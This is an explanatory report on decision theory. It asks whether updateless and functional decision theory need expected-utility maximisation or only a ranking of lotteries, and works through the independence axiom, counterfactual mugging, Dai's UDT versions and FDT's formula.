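# Does updateless decision theory require expected utility, or only a ranking of lotteries?

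## What are lotteries, policies and the independence axiom?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know how things will turn out. Its orthodox rule is to maximise expected utility. The agent assigns a number to each possible outcome, weights each number by the outcome's probability, adds up the results for each option, and takes the option with the highest total. Updateless decision theory (UDT) grew out of Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong. An agent that follows UDT compares whole plans of action, using the probabilities it held before it observed anything. Dai and the proponents of functional decision theory (FDT), a later theory of the same family, usually state their theories as instructions to maximise expected utility. In a 2022 exchange on LessWrong, Scott Garrabrant argued that an updateless agent can do without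 expected utility and needs only a ranking of gambles. Whether he is right depends largely on one assumption about gambles, the independence axiom.

### Outcomes, lotteries and rankings

An outcome describes everything the agent cares about in one way things could turn out. For an agent that cares only about its bank balance, "a balance of 100" is an outcome. If the agent also cares how it got the money, "100, earned" and "100, stolen" are different outcomes.

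A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. Yildiz, in *14.12 Game Theory Lecture Notes Theory of Choice*, gives the example of a coin toss that pays $10 on heads and nothing on tails. A sure thing is a lottery that puts all the probability on one outcome. A lottery's prize can also be another lottery. If a first coin toss decides whether the agent gets to play Yildiz's game, the overall chance of $10 is one quarter. An agent that judges this two-stage gamble only by the overall chance accepts a principle called reduction. Writing every gamble as a probability distribution over outcomes assumes reduction. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Decision Making under Risk* explicitly assume that the agent cares only about consequences and can work out the compound probabilities.

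A total preorder is a ranking that is complete and transitive and allows ties. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, an agent comparing holidays prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If the ranking is transitive, the agent also prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam. Adding Dublin, which the agent likes exactly as much as Bangkok, creates a tie, but the ranking is still a total preorder. If the agent had no view on how Dublin compares with Cardiff, the ranking would be incomplete and therefore not a total preorder.

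### The four axioms and the theorem

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed what conditions a ranking of lotteries must meet for expected utility to reproduce it. Modern textbooks state these conditions as four axioms. In the axioms, pA + (1 − p)C means the lottery that leads to A with probability p and to C otherwise.

1. Completeness: for any lotteries A and B, the agent finds A at least as good as B, or B at least as good as A, or both.
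2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that it prefers pA + (1 − p)C to B, and B to qA + (1 − q)C.
4. Independence: the agent prefers A to B exactly when it prefers pA + (1 − p)C to pB + (1 − p)C, for every C and every p above zero.

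The first two axioms together require preferences to form a total preorder. Both axioms have critics. For instance, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy casts doubt on whether an agent must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty.

Continuity rules out infinitely good and infinitely bad outcomes. Many people say no odds would make them risk their life for $10. But according to the encyclopedia, the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 note, and so accept a tiny chance of death.

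The idea behind the independence axiom is that a comparison of two lotteries should depend only on where they differ. If both contain the same chance of C, then C should not affect the comparison. According to the History of Economic Thought Website's *The Early Debates*, von Neumann and Morgenstern did not state this axiom. Jacob Marschak proposed it in 1950, and Paul Samuelson did so separately in 1952. That same year, Edmond Malinvaud showed that von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms had already implied it.

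The theorem holds for any finite set of outcomes. A ranking of lotteries satisfies all four axioms exactly when there is a function u, giving each outcome a number, such that the agent finds A at least as good as B just in case

Σ A(x) u(x) ≥ Σ B(x) u(x),

where A(x) is the probability of outcome x under A and the sums run over all outcomes. The function is unique up to scale and zero point: a second function v reproduces the same ranking exactly when v = au + b for some positive a and some b. Temperature is similar, in that Celsius and Fahrenheit differ only in the size of a degree and in where zero lies.

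One direction of the proof is easy, since any ranking by expected utility obeys the axioms. For the other, the MIT OpenCourseWare proof constructs a utility function. The axioms guarantee a best and a worst outcome, and a mixture of these two is better when the chance of the best is higher. By continuity, every lottery A is exactly as good as one such mixture, and the chance of the best outcome in that mixture is A's utility, U(A). Now take a lottery that gives A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. Independence allows the agent to replace A and B with their equivalent mixtures without changing how good the whole is. The result is a mixture of only the best and worst outcomes, in which the chance of the best is pU(A) + (1 − p)U(B), so this is the utility of the original lottery.

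Suppose the agent is indifferent between a holiday in Bangkok for sure and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of a holiday in Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of one in Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok has utility 3/4. If Amsterdam has utility 1 and Cardiff has utility 5, Bangkok has utility 4, and the agent still chooses the same holidays and gambles.

### What independence adds

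Completeness, transitivity and continuity already suffice for some continuous function U that gives better lotteries higher numbers. Independence fixes the form of that function. It makes value linear in the probabilities:

U(pA + (1 − p)B) = pU(A) + (1 − p)U(B).

Moving one percentage point of probability from one outcome to another then changes a lottery's value by the same amount, whatever else the lottery contains.

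Lotteries over three outcomes can be drawn as points in a triangle, which economists call the Machina triangle. The horizontal axis shows the probability of the worst outcome, and the vertical axis shows the probability of the best. The middle outcome has the remaining probability. An indifference curve connects lotteries that the agent finds equally good. Under expected utility, according to EconPort, a teaching site for economics, these curves are parallel straight lines with slope (u₂ − u₁)/(u₃ − u₂), where u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the utilities of the worst, middle and best outcomes. In the holiday example, the slope is 3/4 divided by 1/4, or 3. To accept one more percentage point of probability on Amsterdam, the agent requires three more on Cardiff, with all four taken from Bangkok. This exchange rate is the same everywhere in the triangle, whether the agent is nearly sure to get Bangkok or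 nearly sure to get Amsterdam.

Independence makes the indifference curves in the triangle straight and parallel. Suppose lotteries A and B tie. By independence, they still tie after each is mixed with B in the same proportion. The first mixture is pA + (1 − p)B and the second is just B, so every point on the segment from A to B lies on one indifference curve, and the curve is straight. If A and B are instead each mixed with the worst outcome in the same proportion, the two new lotteries also tie. The segment joining them is parallel to the segment from A to B, but shorter and nearer to the worst outcome's corner of the triangle.

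Without independence, the curves may bend or fan out. The best-known example comes from the economist Maurice Allais, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it as a draw from a hundred numbered tickets.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

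Many people prefer L2 to L1, because L2 is certain, and L3 to L4, because a slightly larger risk seems worth a larger prize when they will probably get nothing anyway. Tickets 35 to 100 pay the same in L1 as in L2, and the same in L3 as in L4. On the other tickets, L1 is identical to L3 and L2 to L4, so independence forbids this combination of preferences. No choice of utilities produces both preferences, because the first requires 0.34 u(2,400) to exceed 0.33 u(2,500) + 0.01 u(0), and the second requires the reverse. The other three axioms allow the combination. For this reason, *On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, compares independence to Euclid's parallel postulate, which geometers tried for centuries to derive from the other postulates and which turned out to be optional.

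The usual defence of independence is that an agent that violates it will fall victim to a money pump, a series of offers that makes it pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew the offers in advance. Textbooks also explain the axiom in terms of choices over time. Suppose a coin toss gives the agent C on tails, whatever it has chosen, and A or B on heads. Yildiz explains independence as the requirement that the agent not change its mind after this toss, and so treats it as a kind of "dynamic consistency". But the axiom as written concerns lotteries that the agent compares at a single moment. Reading it as a ban on changing one's mind requires the further assumption that, once the coin has landed heads, the agent ranks A against B as though there had never been a coin, which an updateless agent does not do.

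### Utility that orders and utility that measures

Economists use "utility function" for two different things. An ordinal utility function records only the order of the options. For any finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the ranking is complete and transitive, and any other numbers in the same order represent the ranking equally well. Averages of ordinal utilities are therefore meaningless. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two prizes numbered 2 and 4 average 3, and two prizes numbered 0 and 5 average 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps all the prizes in the same order, but the second pair then has the higher average, 5.

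A cardinal utility function, the kind in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, also fixes the agent's attitude to gambles, so the differences between its values and its curvature are meaningful. Suppose two agents both prefer more money to less. The first agent's utility is the amount of money, and the second's is the square root of the amount. They rank sure sums the same way but rank lotteries differently. For example, the first agent values an asset that pays $100 or nothing on the toss of a fair coin at $50. For the second, in a case that Yildiz works through, the asset's expected utility is half of √100, which is 5, the utility of a sure $25. This agent would pay up to $75 to insure the asset.

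*On The Independence Axiom* argues that the cardinal numbers cannot be a reason to obey independence, because they are derived from the agent's choices among gambles on the assumption that those choices obey it. This is easy to miss if we read the numbers as measures of how good each outcome is, since it then seems obvious that a sensible agent averages them.

If a ranking of lotteries is complete, transitive and continuous, some function U gives better lotteries higher numbers. Some people also call U a "utility function", which causes confusion. An agent with such a ranking maximises U, but it maximises expected utility only if some increasing rescaling of U is a probability-weighted average of numbers attached to outcomes, which requires independence. Whether an agent that violates independence has a utility function therefore depends on which meaning is intended.

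### Policies, priors and updating

The theorem concerns lotteries whose probabilities are given, as in a casino. Most agents have to assign the probabilities themselves, and they often learn things before they act, so we need two more terms to describe their choices.

A policy is a function that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. An agent that hears a forecast of rain or sun and then takes or leaves an umbrella has four policies: always take it, never take it, take it only on a forecast of rain, and take it only on a forecast of sun. The prior is the set of probabilities the agent holds before any observation, say 30 per cent for rain. Suppose the forecast is never wrong. The policy of taking the umbrella only on a forecast of rain then yields a lottery with a 30 per cent chance of a wet day with an umbrella and a 70 per cent chance of a dry day without one. Each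 of the other policies also yields a lottery, so, given a prior, ranking policies means ranking the lotteries they yield.

An updating agent waits for the forecast before ranking anything. When it hears "rain", it sets the probability of sun to zero, scales up the rest, and ranks only what can still happen. An updateless agent ranks the four policies by its prior and then follows the best one, whatever it observes. In the umbrella example, the two agents behave alike if both maximise expected utility. What an agent does on a forecast of rain doesn't affect what happens on a sunny day, so the expected utility of a policy is the sum of a rainy part and a sunny part, and the agent can maximise each part separately.

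An updateless agent still responds to evidence. One example in Dai's post is an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red, and it earns a logarithmic score for accuracy. The agent looks for the function from past draws to predictions that has the highest average score over all the orders in which the balls might come out. The best function gives the share of red balls among those left, which is 1/2 at first and then 4/9 if the first ball was red. A Bayesian who updates on every draw would make the same predictions.

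### Counterfactual mugging

The two kinds of agent choose differently when an action in one case affects what happens in another. The standard example comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a being that predicts choices reliably and never lies, has tossed a fair coin. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay $100 on tails. The coin landed tails, and Omega asks for the $100. The agent learns of the arrangement only now, so it could not have bound itself by contract beforehand, and it will never meet Omega again.

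Dai restated the problem as a short computer program in which heads is the unlucky side. The agent starts with a balance of 100. On heads, Omega asks it for 100. On tails, Omega adds 10,000 to the balance if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The agent faces a real choice only on heads, so the two policies that matter are paying and refusing to pay.

| Policy | Balance on heads | Balance on tails | Expected balance |
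|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on heads | 0 | 10,100 | 5,050 |
| Refuse on heads | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If utility is the balance, paying is better by 4,950. Nesov's assignment of the coin's sides gives the same margin. Paying can be better even if Omega sometimes predicts wrongly. If each prediction is right with probability r, the expected balance is 50 + 5,000r for paying and 5,100 − 5,000r for refusing, so paying is better whenever r exceeds 0.505.

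If the coin lands heads, an updating agent stops considering tails. It can choose between a balance of 0 if it pays and 100 if it refuses, so it refuses. Before the toss, the same agent would have judged refusing to be a much worse policy than paying, and an Omega that can predict its refusal will give it nothing on tails. The updateless agent also sees heads and knows that paying the $100 will now gain it nothing, but it pays because its best policy includes paying on heads. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal decision theory, which counts only what an act brings about, and evidential decision theory, which counts what an act is evidence for, both refuse, while updateless decision theory pays.

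The calculation in the table used expected utility, with utility equal to money, but being updateless doesn't require that. It determines when an agent ranks its policies and which probabilities it uses, not how it ranks the resulting lotteries. An agent could instead rank lotteries only by their worst outcome. Paying could leave this agent with 0, and refusing guarantees it 100, so it ranks refusing higher before the toss. It keeps that ranking after heads and refuses to pay, yet it is as updateless as Dai's agent.

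An updateless agent has a prior, a set of policies, and one lottery for each policy, and it must pick the best. Must its ranking of those lotteries satisfy independence and the other three axioms, so that the expectation of some utility function reproduces it, or is any total preorder enough?

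## Where do UDT and FDT assume expected utility?

Dai's original definition of UDT, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, contains a utility function and an expectation, but the expectation covers only the agent's uncertainty about mathematics. The utility function determines how the agent weighs one possible universe against another, and it need not take an average over them. Later versions of UDT, and FDT after them, changed what the agent chooses and how it works out the consequences, but kept the expectation without a new argument for it.

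### Preferences about programs

Dai asks readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, S, which receives an input X containing all the AI's memories and sensory data and must return an output Y. Dai treats the universe as a program that runs S as a subroutine. If S returned a different output on X, every program that calls S with X would run differently. So would any program that calls another algorithm whose outputs must logically match those of S. This is how S's output can affect Omega's prediction in counterfactual mugging, even though Omega doesn't wait for S to act before predicting.

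The AI may not know which program its universe is, so it has preferences about how a list of candidate programs, P1, P2, P3 and so on, would run. Dai writes E1 for an execution history of P1, a record of what happens when P1 runs, and E2 for an execution history of P2. The utility function U assigns a single number to each vector ⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩, so it rates the histories of all the candidate universes together.

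Under this definition, which Dai later named UDT1, the agent does three things when it receives X:

1. For each possible output Y, it uses what Dai calls its "mathematical intuition" to judge how likely each vector would be if S returned Y on X. The result is a probability distribution, P_Y.
2. It calculates the expected utility of Y, Σ P_Y(⟨E1, E2, …⟩) U(⟨E1, E2, …⟩), where the sum runs over all the vectors.
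3. It returns the output with the highest expected utility.

The agent needs probabilities because it cannot deduce everything that follows from its output. For instance, Omega's prediction might come from a computation too long for the agent to check, so the agent is unsure of the result even though it is a mathematical fact. In Dai's version of counterfactual mugging, P_Y covers only this mathematical uncertainty. It doesn't cover the coin toss, because the vector already contains both the run where the coin lands heads and the run where it lands tails.

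### When the utility function contains a prior

Dai states a condition under which the familiar picture of beliefs and values returns. If the agent's preferences about what happens in one program do not depend on what happens in the others, they split into a probability for each program and a utility function for each program:

U(⟨E1, E2, …⟩) = p₁u₁(E1) + p₂u₂(E2) + …

The numbers p₁, p₂ and so on then serve as a prior, and U is an expected utility. The condition is a version of the independence axiom, with possible universes in place of the branches of a lottery. UDT1 doesn't require the condition, and Dai defines utility on whole vectors so that the theory also covers agents that don't meet it.

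His own treatment of counterfactual mugging uses the special case. The agent's goal is to maximise half its balance on heads plus half its balance on tails, so the coin's probabilities sit inside U. The accuracy of Omega's prediction comes from the mathematical intuition. If the intuition gives probability r to a correct prediction, the expected utility of paying is

r(½ × 0 + ½ × 10,100) + (1 − r)(½ × 0 + ½ × 100) = 50 + 5,000r.

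The ordinary calculation with a prior gave the same figure, so a reader can easily miss that the probabilities come from two different sources.

To see the difference, suppose U is the smaller of the two balances. The agent then refuses to pay, as would an agent that ranks lotteries by their worst outcome. The agent violates independence in how it judges the coin toss, but it still follows Dai's rule exactly and maximises the expectation of U.

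A discussion on LessWrong produced another example. The participants disagreed about whether a UDT agent keeps a separate probability distribution over worlds, and one of them imagined an agent that cares about chocolate in two programs. It might care about the total amount in P1 and P2, or about the product of the two amounts. Suppose it has these options:

| Option | Bars in P1 | Bars in P2 | Sum | Product |
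|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Lopsided | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

An agent that cares about the sum takes the lopsided option, as though it gave each program a probability of one half and wanted as much chocolate as possible on average. An agent that cares about the product takes the even option. We cannot describe this agent in the same way, because it wants more chocolate in P1 only when P2 contains some.

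Dai gave an example in which the agent's preference in one program reverses depending on what the other contains. He offers three boxes. One contains an apple, another contains an orange, and the third costs a penny and contains one or the other, depending on a coin he has already tossed. An agent that maximises expected utility over fruit has no reason to pay for the third box, since the mixture can't be better than both an apple and an orange. A UDT1 agent might want an apple in one program and an orange in the other, and not mind which is which, in which case it would pay. It would then prefer an orange in P2 if P1 contains an apple, and an apple in P2 if P1 contains an orange. No sum of separate utilities for the two programs can represent this, because the utility function for P2 would have to rank each fruit above the other.

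Several people objected that a utility function can take account of anything, including how other programs run. The agent does have a utility function, as they said, but its inputs are vectors, not pieces of fruit. The agent violates independence if an outcome is defined as what happens in one program, but not if it is defined as the whole vector. This report uses the second definition because an outcome must include everything the agent cares about.

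One of Dai's practical remarks does depend on the sum. He writes that if a program never calls S with X, and is logically independent of S's output, the agent can safely ignore that program when computing the consequences of a choice. The agent therefore doesn't need Bayesian updating to set the program's probability to zero. When U is a sum, the ignored program adds the same amount to every option, so leaving it out doesn't change their ranking. But the agent with the fruit boxes can't choose well in P1 without knowing which fruit is in P2, even if nothing it does will change that fruit. Its choice violates separability, the assumption that a choice depends only on what can still happen from that point.

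### The temporary placeholder

Dai writes that a utility function on vectors can always represent the agent's preferences. If there are finitely many vectors and the ranking is a total preorder, an ordinal utility function is enough to represent them. But step 2 averages utilities, which requires a cardinal utility function.

The product of chocolate bars illustrates this. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so if both programs contain some chocolate, an agent that multiplies the two amounts ranks the vectors in the same order as one that adds their logarithms. Now suppose one output leads to 2 bars in each program for certain. Another leads to 1 bar in each if some distant digit of π is even, and to 3 bars in each if it is odd. The agent can't calculate the digit and thinks both cases are equally likely.

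| Output | Expected product | Expected sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bars in each program | 4 | log 4 |
| 1 or 3 bars in each program | (1 + 9)/2 = 5 | (log 1 + log 9)/2 = log 3 |

The agent that uses the product gambles on the digit, and the agent that adds logarithms does not. Both rank known results the same way, so something besides that ranking must determine how they treat mathematical uncertainty. If either agent knew the digit, each output would lead to one vector for certain, and only the order of the vectors would matter.

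Dai gives no argument for averaging here. In a parenthesis after the formula, he writes that it assumes expected utility maximisation is the right way to deal with mathematical uncertainty, and he calls this a "temporary placeholder" until someone solves that problem. He also says that how to handle mathematical uncertainty is an open problem and that he is simply assuming a subroutine that produces the probabilities. In his last example, an agent has preferences over all mathematical structures, and he suggests that "an ordering or utility function" might represent them, but an agent with only an ordering could not carry out step 2.

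In a March 2026 comment on *On The Independence Axiom*, Dai returned to the parenthesis and wrote that, as far as he knew, the problem was still open. He also said that UDT came partly from asking what happens without independence, a question he had raised in 2009 about indexical uncertainty (uncertainty about where or when one is). He offered the parenthesis as a possible answer to Garrabrant, who had found it weird to formalise UDT in terms of expected utility.

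The placeholder concerns only mathematics, not coins or weather. But a real agent has limited computing power, so it will be unsure of almost everything its candidate universes do. So in nearly every realistic choice, a UDT1 agent relies on the part of the definition that Dai left unsettled.

### Choosing a whole mapping

In February 2010 Dai described a problem that UDT1 seemed unable to solve. Omega has copied the agent and given the copies the numbers 1 and 2. Each copy must choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing otherwise.

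UDT1 considers one output for the input it has received, so copy 1 has to work out what choosing A would imply about copy 2's choice. If it implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, and the copies get nothing either way. If it implies that copy 2 chooses B, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses A. Both choices then yield $10, and copy 1 may as well choose A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so they get nothing.

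In Dai's revision, UDT1.1, the agent compares whole mappings from inputs to outputs, picks the best one, and only then looks up what that mapping prescribes for its input. Of the four mappings in this problem, the two that give the copies different options each earn $10, and the other two earn nothing. The two best mappings tie, but both copies run the same algorithm and break the tie in the same way, so one chooses A and the other B.

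One reader replied that a UDT1 agent could also succeed if its designer gave it a suitable mathematical intuition. Another called this cheating, because the designer would have chosen the strategies beforehand and attributed them to the intuition. UDT1.1 avoids the dispute by making the choice of strategy explicit. A UDT1.1 agent ranks whole policies, which are mappings from inputs to outputs, as the definition of an updateless agent requires.

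The change concerned what the agent ranks, not whether it should rank by expected utility. The problem of the two copies does not test the latter, because each mapping's payoff is certain and the agent needs to know only that $10 is better than nothing.

McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, restated both versions in formal notation. For UDT1.1 the formula is

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E).

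Here f is an input–output mapping, E is a vector of execution histories, and M(f, E) is the probability, according to the mathematical intuition, that the programs would run as E describes if the algorithm implemented f. The sum is over all vectors E. The agent finds the mapping f* with the largest sum and, on input X, returns f*(X). It can do this calculation before it receives any input. In McAllister's version of UDT1, the corresponding probability is M(X, Y, E), which depends on a single input X and a single output Y.

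McAllister lists the utility function among the things a designer must specify. It can be any function from vectors to real numbers, so this version also permits the agent that looks only at its smaller balance. McAllister's note leaves out almost all the motivation, including Dai's cautionary remark about a placeholder. Anyone who learned UDT from the formula would think the expectation is as much a part of the theory as the choice of a whole mapping.

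### An assumption made for simplicity

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) assume von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences "for simplicity", and add in the same footnote that the problems of decision theory arise however one encodes preferences. They ask how an agent should work out what would happen if it took an action that it will not in fact take. They also argue that expected utility maximisation cannot by itself determine the best action, because an agent also needs a method for constructing the hypothetical situations it compares, and causal and evidential decision theory supply different methods.

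They describe policy selection, the part of UDT that makes it updateless, without mentioning expected utility. The agent goes through the mappings from observations to actions, selects the best one according to its preferences, and applies it to what it observes.

Their examples support the footnote. In one, a researcher can release a virus that will cost an AI system $150 million unless it pays him $100 million. He can predict the system's behaviour and will release the virus only if he is quite sure that the system will pay. If his predictions are perfect, the system loses nothing if its policy is to refuse and $100 million if its policy is to pay. Both results are certain, so any agent that prefers to lose less money will refuse.

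Another example includes a real probability, a 0.4 per cent chance that a company is about to suffer a scandal that would cost the system $150 million. A researcher who knows whether there is a scandal sends a demand for $100 million if there is no scandal and he predicts that the system would pay, or if there is a scandal and he predicts that it would refuse.

| Policy | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) |
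|---|---|---|
| Pay on demand | Lose $100 million | Lose $150 million |
| Refuse | Lose nothing | Lose $150 million |

Refusing is better if there is no scandal and equally good if there is one. An agent can see this without averaging, and the chance of a scandal makes no difference as long as it is below 100 per cent. Evidential decision theory still recommends paying once the demand arrives, because paying would be evidence that there is no scandal. Soares and Fallenstein argue that the error lies in how the agent constructs its hypothetical situations. A different way of ranking lotteries would not remove it.

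In counterfactual mugging, by contrast, paying gives a lower balance on heads and a higher one on tails, so the agent has to trade one against the other. The footnote is right that the question of what to compare arises for any kind of preferences, but different kinds may lead to different answers.

### The formula for functional decision theory

The fullest statement of FDT comes from Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*. They describe FDT, causal decision theory and evidential decision theory as three expected utility theories that differ in how they fill in "what would happen if the agent did this". The formula for FDT is

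FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

P is the agent's probability distribution, G is a graph showing which facts depend on which, and x is what the agent has observed. V is the utility of the outcome, E stands for expectation, and argmaxₐ picks the action a with the highest expected utility. Inside the brackets, FDT(P, G, x) is a variable in the agent's model of the world that represents the output of the agent's own decision procedure. The operator *do*, from Judea Pearl's work on causation, sets this variable to a and recalculates everything that depends on it, including any good prediction of the agent's choice.

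In the formula for FDT, the observation x only determines which output the agent sets. The agent asks what would happen if its procedure returned a on input x, and it takes the expectation over P without conditioning on x. In the corresponding formula for causal decision theory, the agent conditions on x, so it gives no weight to situations that x rules out.

Parfit's hitchhiker, one of the problems in the paper, shows the effect. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver will take it to the city if it will pay $1,000 on arrival, and she can tell with 99 per cent accuracy whether it is lying. Being left in the desert is as bad as losing $1,000,000. Once in the city, a causal decision theorist conditions on having arrived, compares losing $1,000 with losing nothing, and refuses to pay. Under FDT, what the agent would do in the city also affects whether the driver takes it there. If she is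 equally accurate about honest and dishonest passengers, the expected values are

- pay: 0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −10,990
- refuse: 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × (−1,000,000) = −990,000.

The agent pays. Its calculation gives weight to dying in the desert, although it can see that it is in the city.

The formula selects an action, not a policy. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version in which the agent chooses among policies, and that the difference matters in some multi-agent problems but not in their paper. Dai's two-copies problem looks like one where it matters, because the formula, like UDT1, sets the output for one input at a time.

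FDT is stricter than UDT1 about expected utility. Its distribution P covers mathematical facts as well as ordinary ones. For example, P can include a variable for the value of 6288 + 1048, and the agent should put most of its probability on 7336. FDT assigns utility to a single outcome, not to a vector of everything that happens in all the possible universes. The agent therefore averages over the coin and over Omega's computation in the same way. Unlike a UDT1 agent, an FDT agent cannot rank policies by the smaller of its balances on heads and tails.

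The assumption of expected utility affects some of the best-known results, including FDT's recommendation in Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor, who is right 99 per cent of the time, expected the agent to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate an expected $990,000 for taking only the opaque box and $11,000 for taking both, so FDT recommends taking one. An agent that followed FDT in every other respect but ranked lotteries by their worst outcome would take both, because that guarantees $1,000, while taking one could leave it with nothing. If the predictor were perfect, taking one box would yield $1,000,000 for certain and taking both would yield $1,000, so the agent would take one as long as it preferred more money to less.

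### What the authors offer in support

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some support for expected utility by citing a representation theorem by the philosopher James Joyce. As with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent that satisfies certain axioms will want to maximise expected utility. Joyce's axioms cover the agent's conditional preferences and judgements of likelihood, and his result also requires some account of what would happen if the agent acted in various ways. Joyce leaves that account open. He holds that causal and evidential decision theorists agree about how to value prospects and disagree only about the standpoint from which to assess them. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT also differs only in its standpoint, so the theorem applies to it as well.

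This shows that FDT is compatible with Joyce's axioms, but it gives an agent a reason to maximise expected utility only if the agent has a reason to accept those axioms. The authors take the axioms from Joyce without defending them for an agent that does not update, which leaves a gap if the usual defence of such axioms relies on updating.

Their main argument for FDT cannot justify assuming expected utility. They argue that FDT agents achieve more utility than agents that follow the other two theories, where the utility achieved is what one would expect an agent to get on average if it faced a problem repeatedly. This measure of success is an expected utility. We can use it to compare the three theories because they all accept expected utility and disagree about hypothetical situations. If we used it to compare FDT with a theory that ranks lotteries in another way, the comparison would favour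 expected utility from the outset.

None of these authors, then, derives expected utility from the idea of choosing without updating:

| Definition | What the agent chooses | Status of expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| UDT1 (Dai) | One output for the input received | Provisional for mathematical uncertainty, optional for uncertainty about which universe is real |
| UDT1.1 (as McAllister states it) | A whole input–output mapping | Assumed in the formula, without Dai's caution |
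| Policy selection (Soares and Fallenstein) | A policy | Assumed for simplicity |
| FDT (Yudkowsky and Soares) | An action, though the authors prefer policies | Assumed, on the strength of Joyce's axioms |

In the three formulas, the agent first works out how likely each result would be under each option, then calculates expected utility by multiplying each probability by the result's utility and adding up. Everything that distinguishes UDT and FDT from their rivals, including not conditioning on what the agent sees, is in the first step.

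## Can a ranking of lotteries replace the utility function?

Garrabrant suggested replacing the averaging step in the formulas for UDT and FDT with a ranking. In a discussion that *On The Independence Axiom* dates to December 2022, a reader asked him what justified the expected-utility framework if an updateless agent need not accept any form of separability. He replied that UDT could take a ranking of lotteries as its input. The ranking must be a total preorder, but it may violate independence. Each policy results in a lottery, and the agent chooses the policy whose lottery it ranks highest.

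Garrabrant called expected utility maximisation a mistake, but he claimed only that rational agents don't need a utility function, not that they can't have one. He also said he had no coherent decision theory to replace the existing ones. He agreed that UDT, as people usually define it, maximises expected utility over policies. But he used "updateless" more broadly, for any agent that does not condition on its observations and forget the other possible worlds, and his proposal is about these agents.

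### The procedure

To choose in the way Garrabrant describes, an agent needs four things:

1. A set of policies.
2. A prior, together with some account of what would happen under each policy, including what a predictor would do. These turn each policy into a lottery.
3. A total preorder over lotteries.
4. A rule that picks one policy from those at the top of the ranking.

As in UDT1.1, the agent does all this before it observes anything. The fourth item matters only for ties, but Dai's two copies needed it in order to choose different options.

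The umbrella example, with its 30 per cent chance of rain and perfect forecast, shows the procedure at work without any utilities. Suppose the agent ranks lotteries by the chance of getting wet, and among lotteries with the same chance of that, by the chance of carrying an umbrella. In both cases it prefers the lower chance. Its ranking of the four policies, from best to worst, is:

| Policy | Chance of getting wet | Chance of carrying an umbrella |
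|---|---|---|
| Take it only on a forecast of rain | 0% | 30% |
| Always take it | 0% | 100% |
| Never take it | 30% | 0% |
| Take it only on a forecast of sun | 30% | 70% |

The agent prefers a dry day without an umbrella to a dry day with one, and prefers either to getting wet. But it ranks any lottery between a dry day without an umbrella and getting wet below a certain dry day with an umbrella, however small the chance of getting wet. This ranking violates continuity, so no utility function has an expectation that reproduces it for all lotteries. The agent can still choose a policy, which is to take the umbrella only when the forecast is for rain.

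### Is there always a best policy?

If there are finitely many policies, at least one is best. The agent can find one by going down the list and keeping the better policy from each comparison, or either one if they tie. Completeness guarantees that every comparison has a result, and transitivity guarantees that the last policy kept is at least as good as all the others, including those the agent never compared with it directly. This argument applies, for example, to an agent with ten possible observations and two actions for each, which has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, policies.

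With infinitely many policies, there may be no best one. Suppose policy n gives a 1 − 1/n chance of a prize, so policy 2 gives 1/2 and policy 3 gives 2/3. Each policy is worse than the next, and the chances approach certainty without reaching it. An agent that maximises expected utility has the same problem, so using only a ranking does not cause it. Mathematicians rule out such cases by requiring the set of available lotteries to be compact, which here means that every infinite sequence of available lotteries has a subsequence that converges to an available lottery.

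Compactness alone does not guarantee a best option. Suppose an agent can spend any sum from nothing to $1,000 on medical research, and each dollar adds one in a million to the chance of a cure. The agent insists on some chance of a cure but otherwise wants to keep as much money as possible. Spending nothing gives it no chance, and for any positive sum, spending half as much would be better. There is no best option, even though no option is missing this time, because the agent's ranking jumps when the chance of a cure reaches zero.

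A continuity condition rules out such jumps. If every lottery in a sequence is at least as good as B, and the sequence converges to some lottery, that lottery must also be at least as good as B. This differs slightly from von Neumann and Morgenstern's third axiom, which concerns only mixtures of three lotteries.

With this condition and compactness, a best lottery exists. For each available lottery B, take the set of available lotteries at least as good as B. By continuity, each set contains its limits. Any finite number of these sets share a member, since the best of the corresponding Bs belongs to all of them. By compactness, all the sets therefore share a member, which is at least as good as every available lottery.

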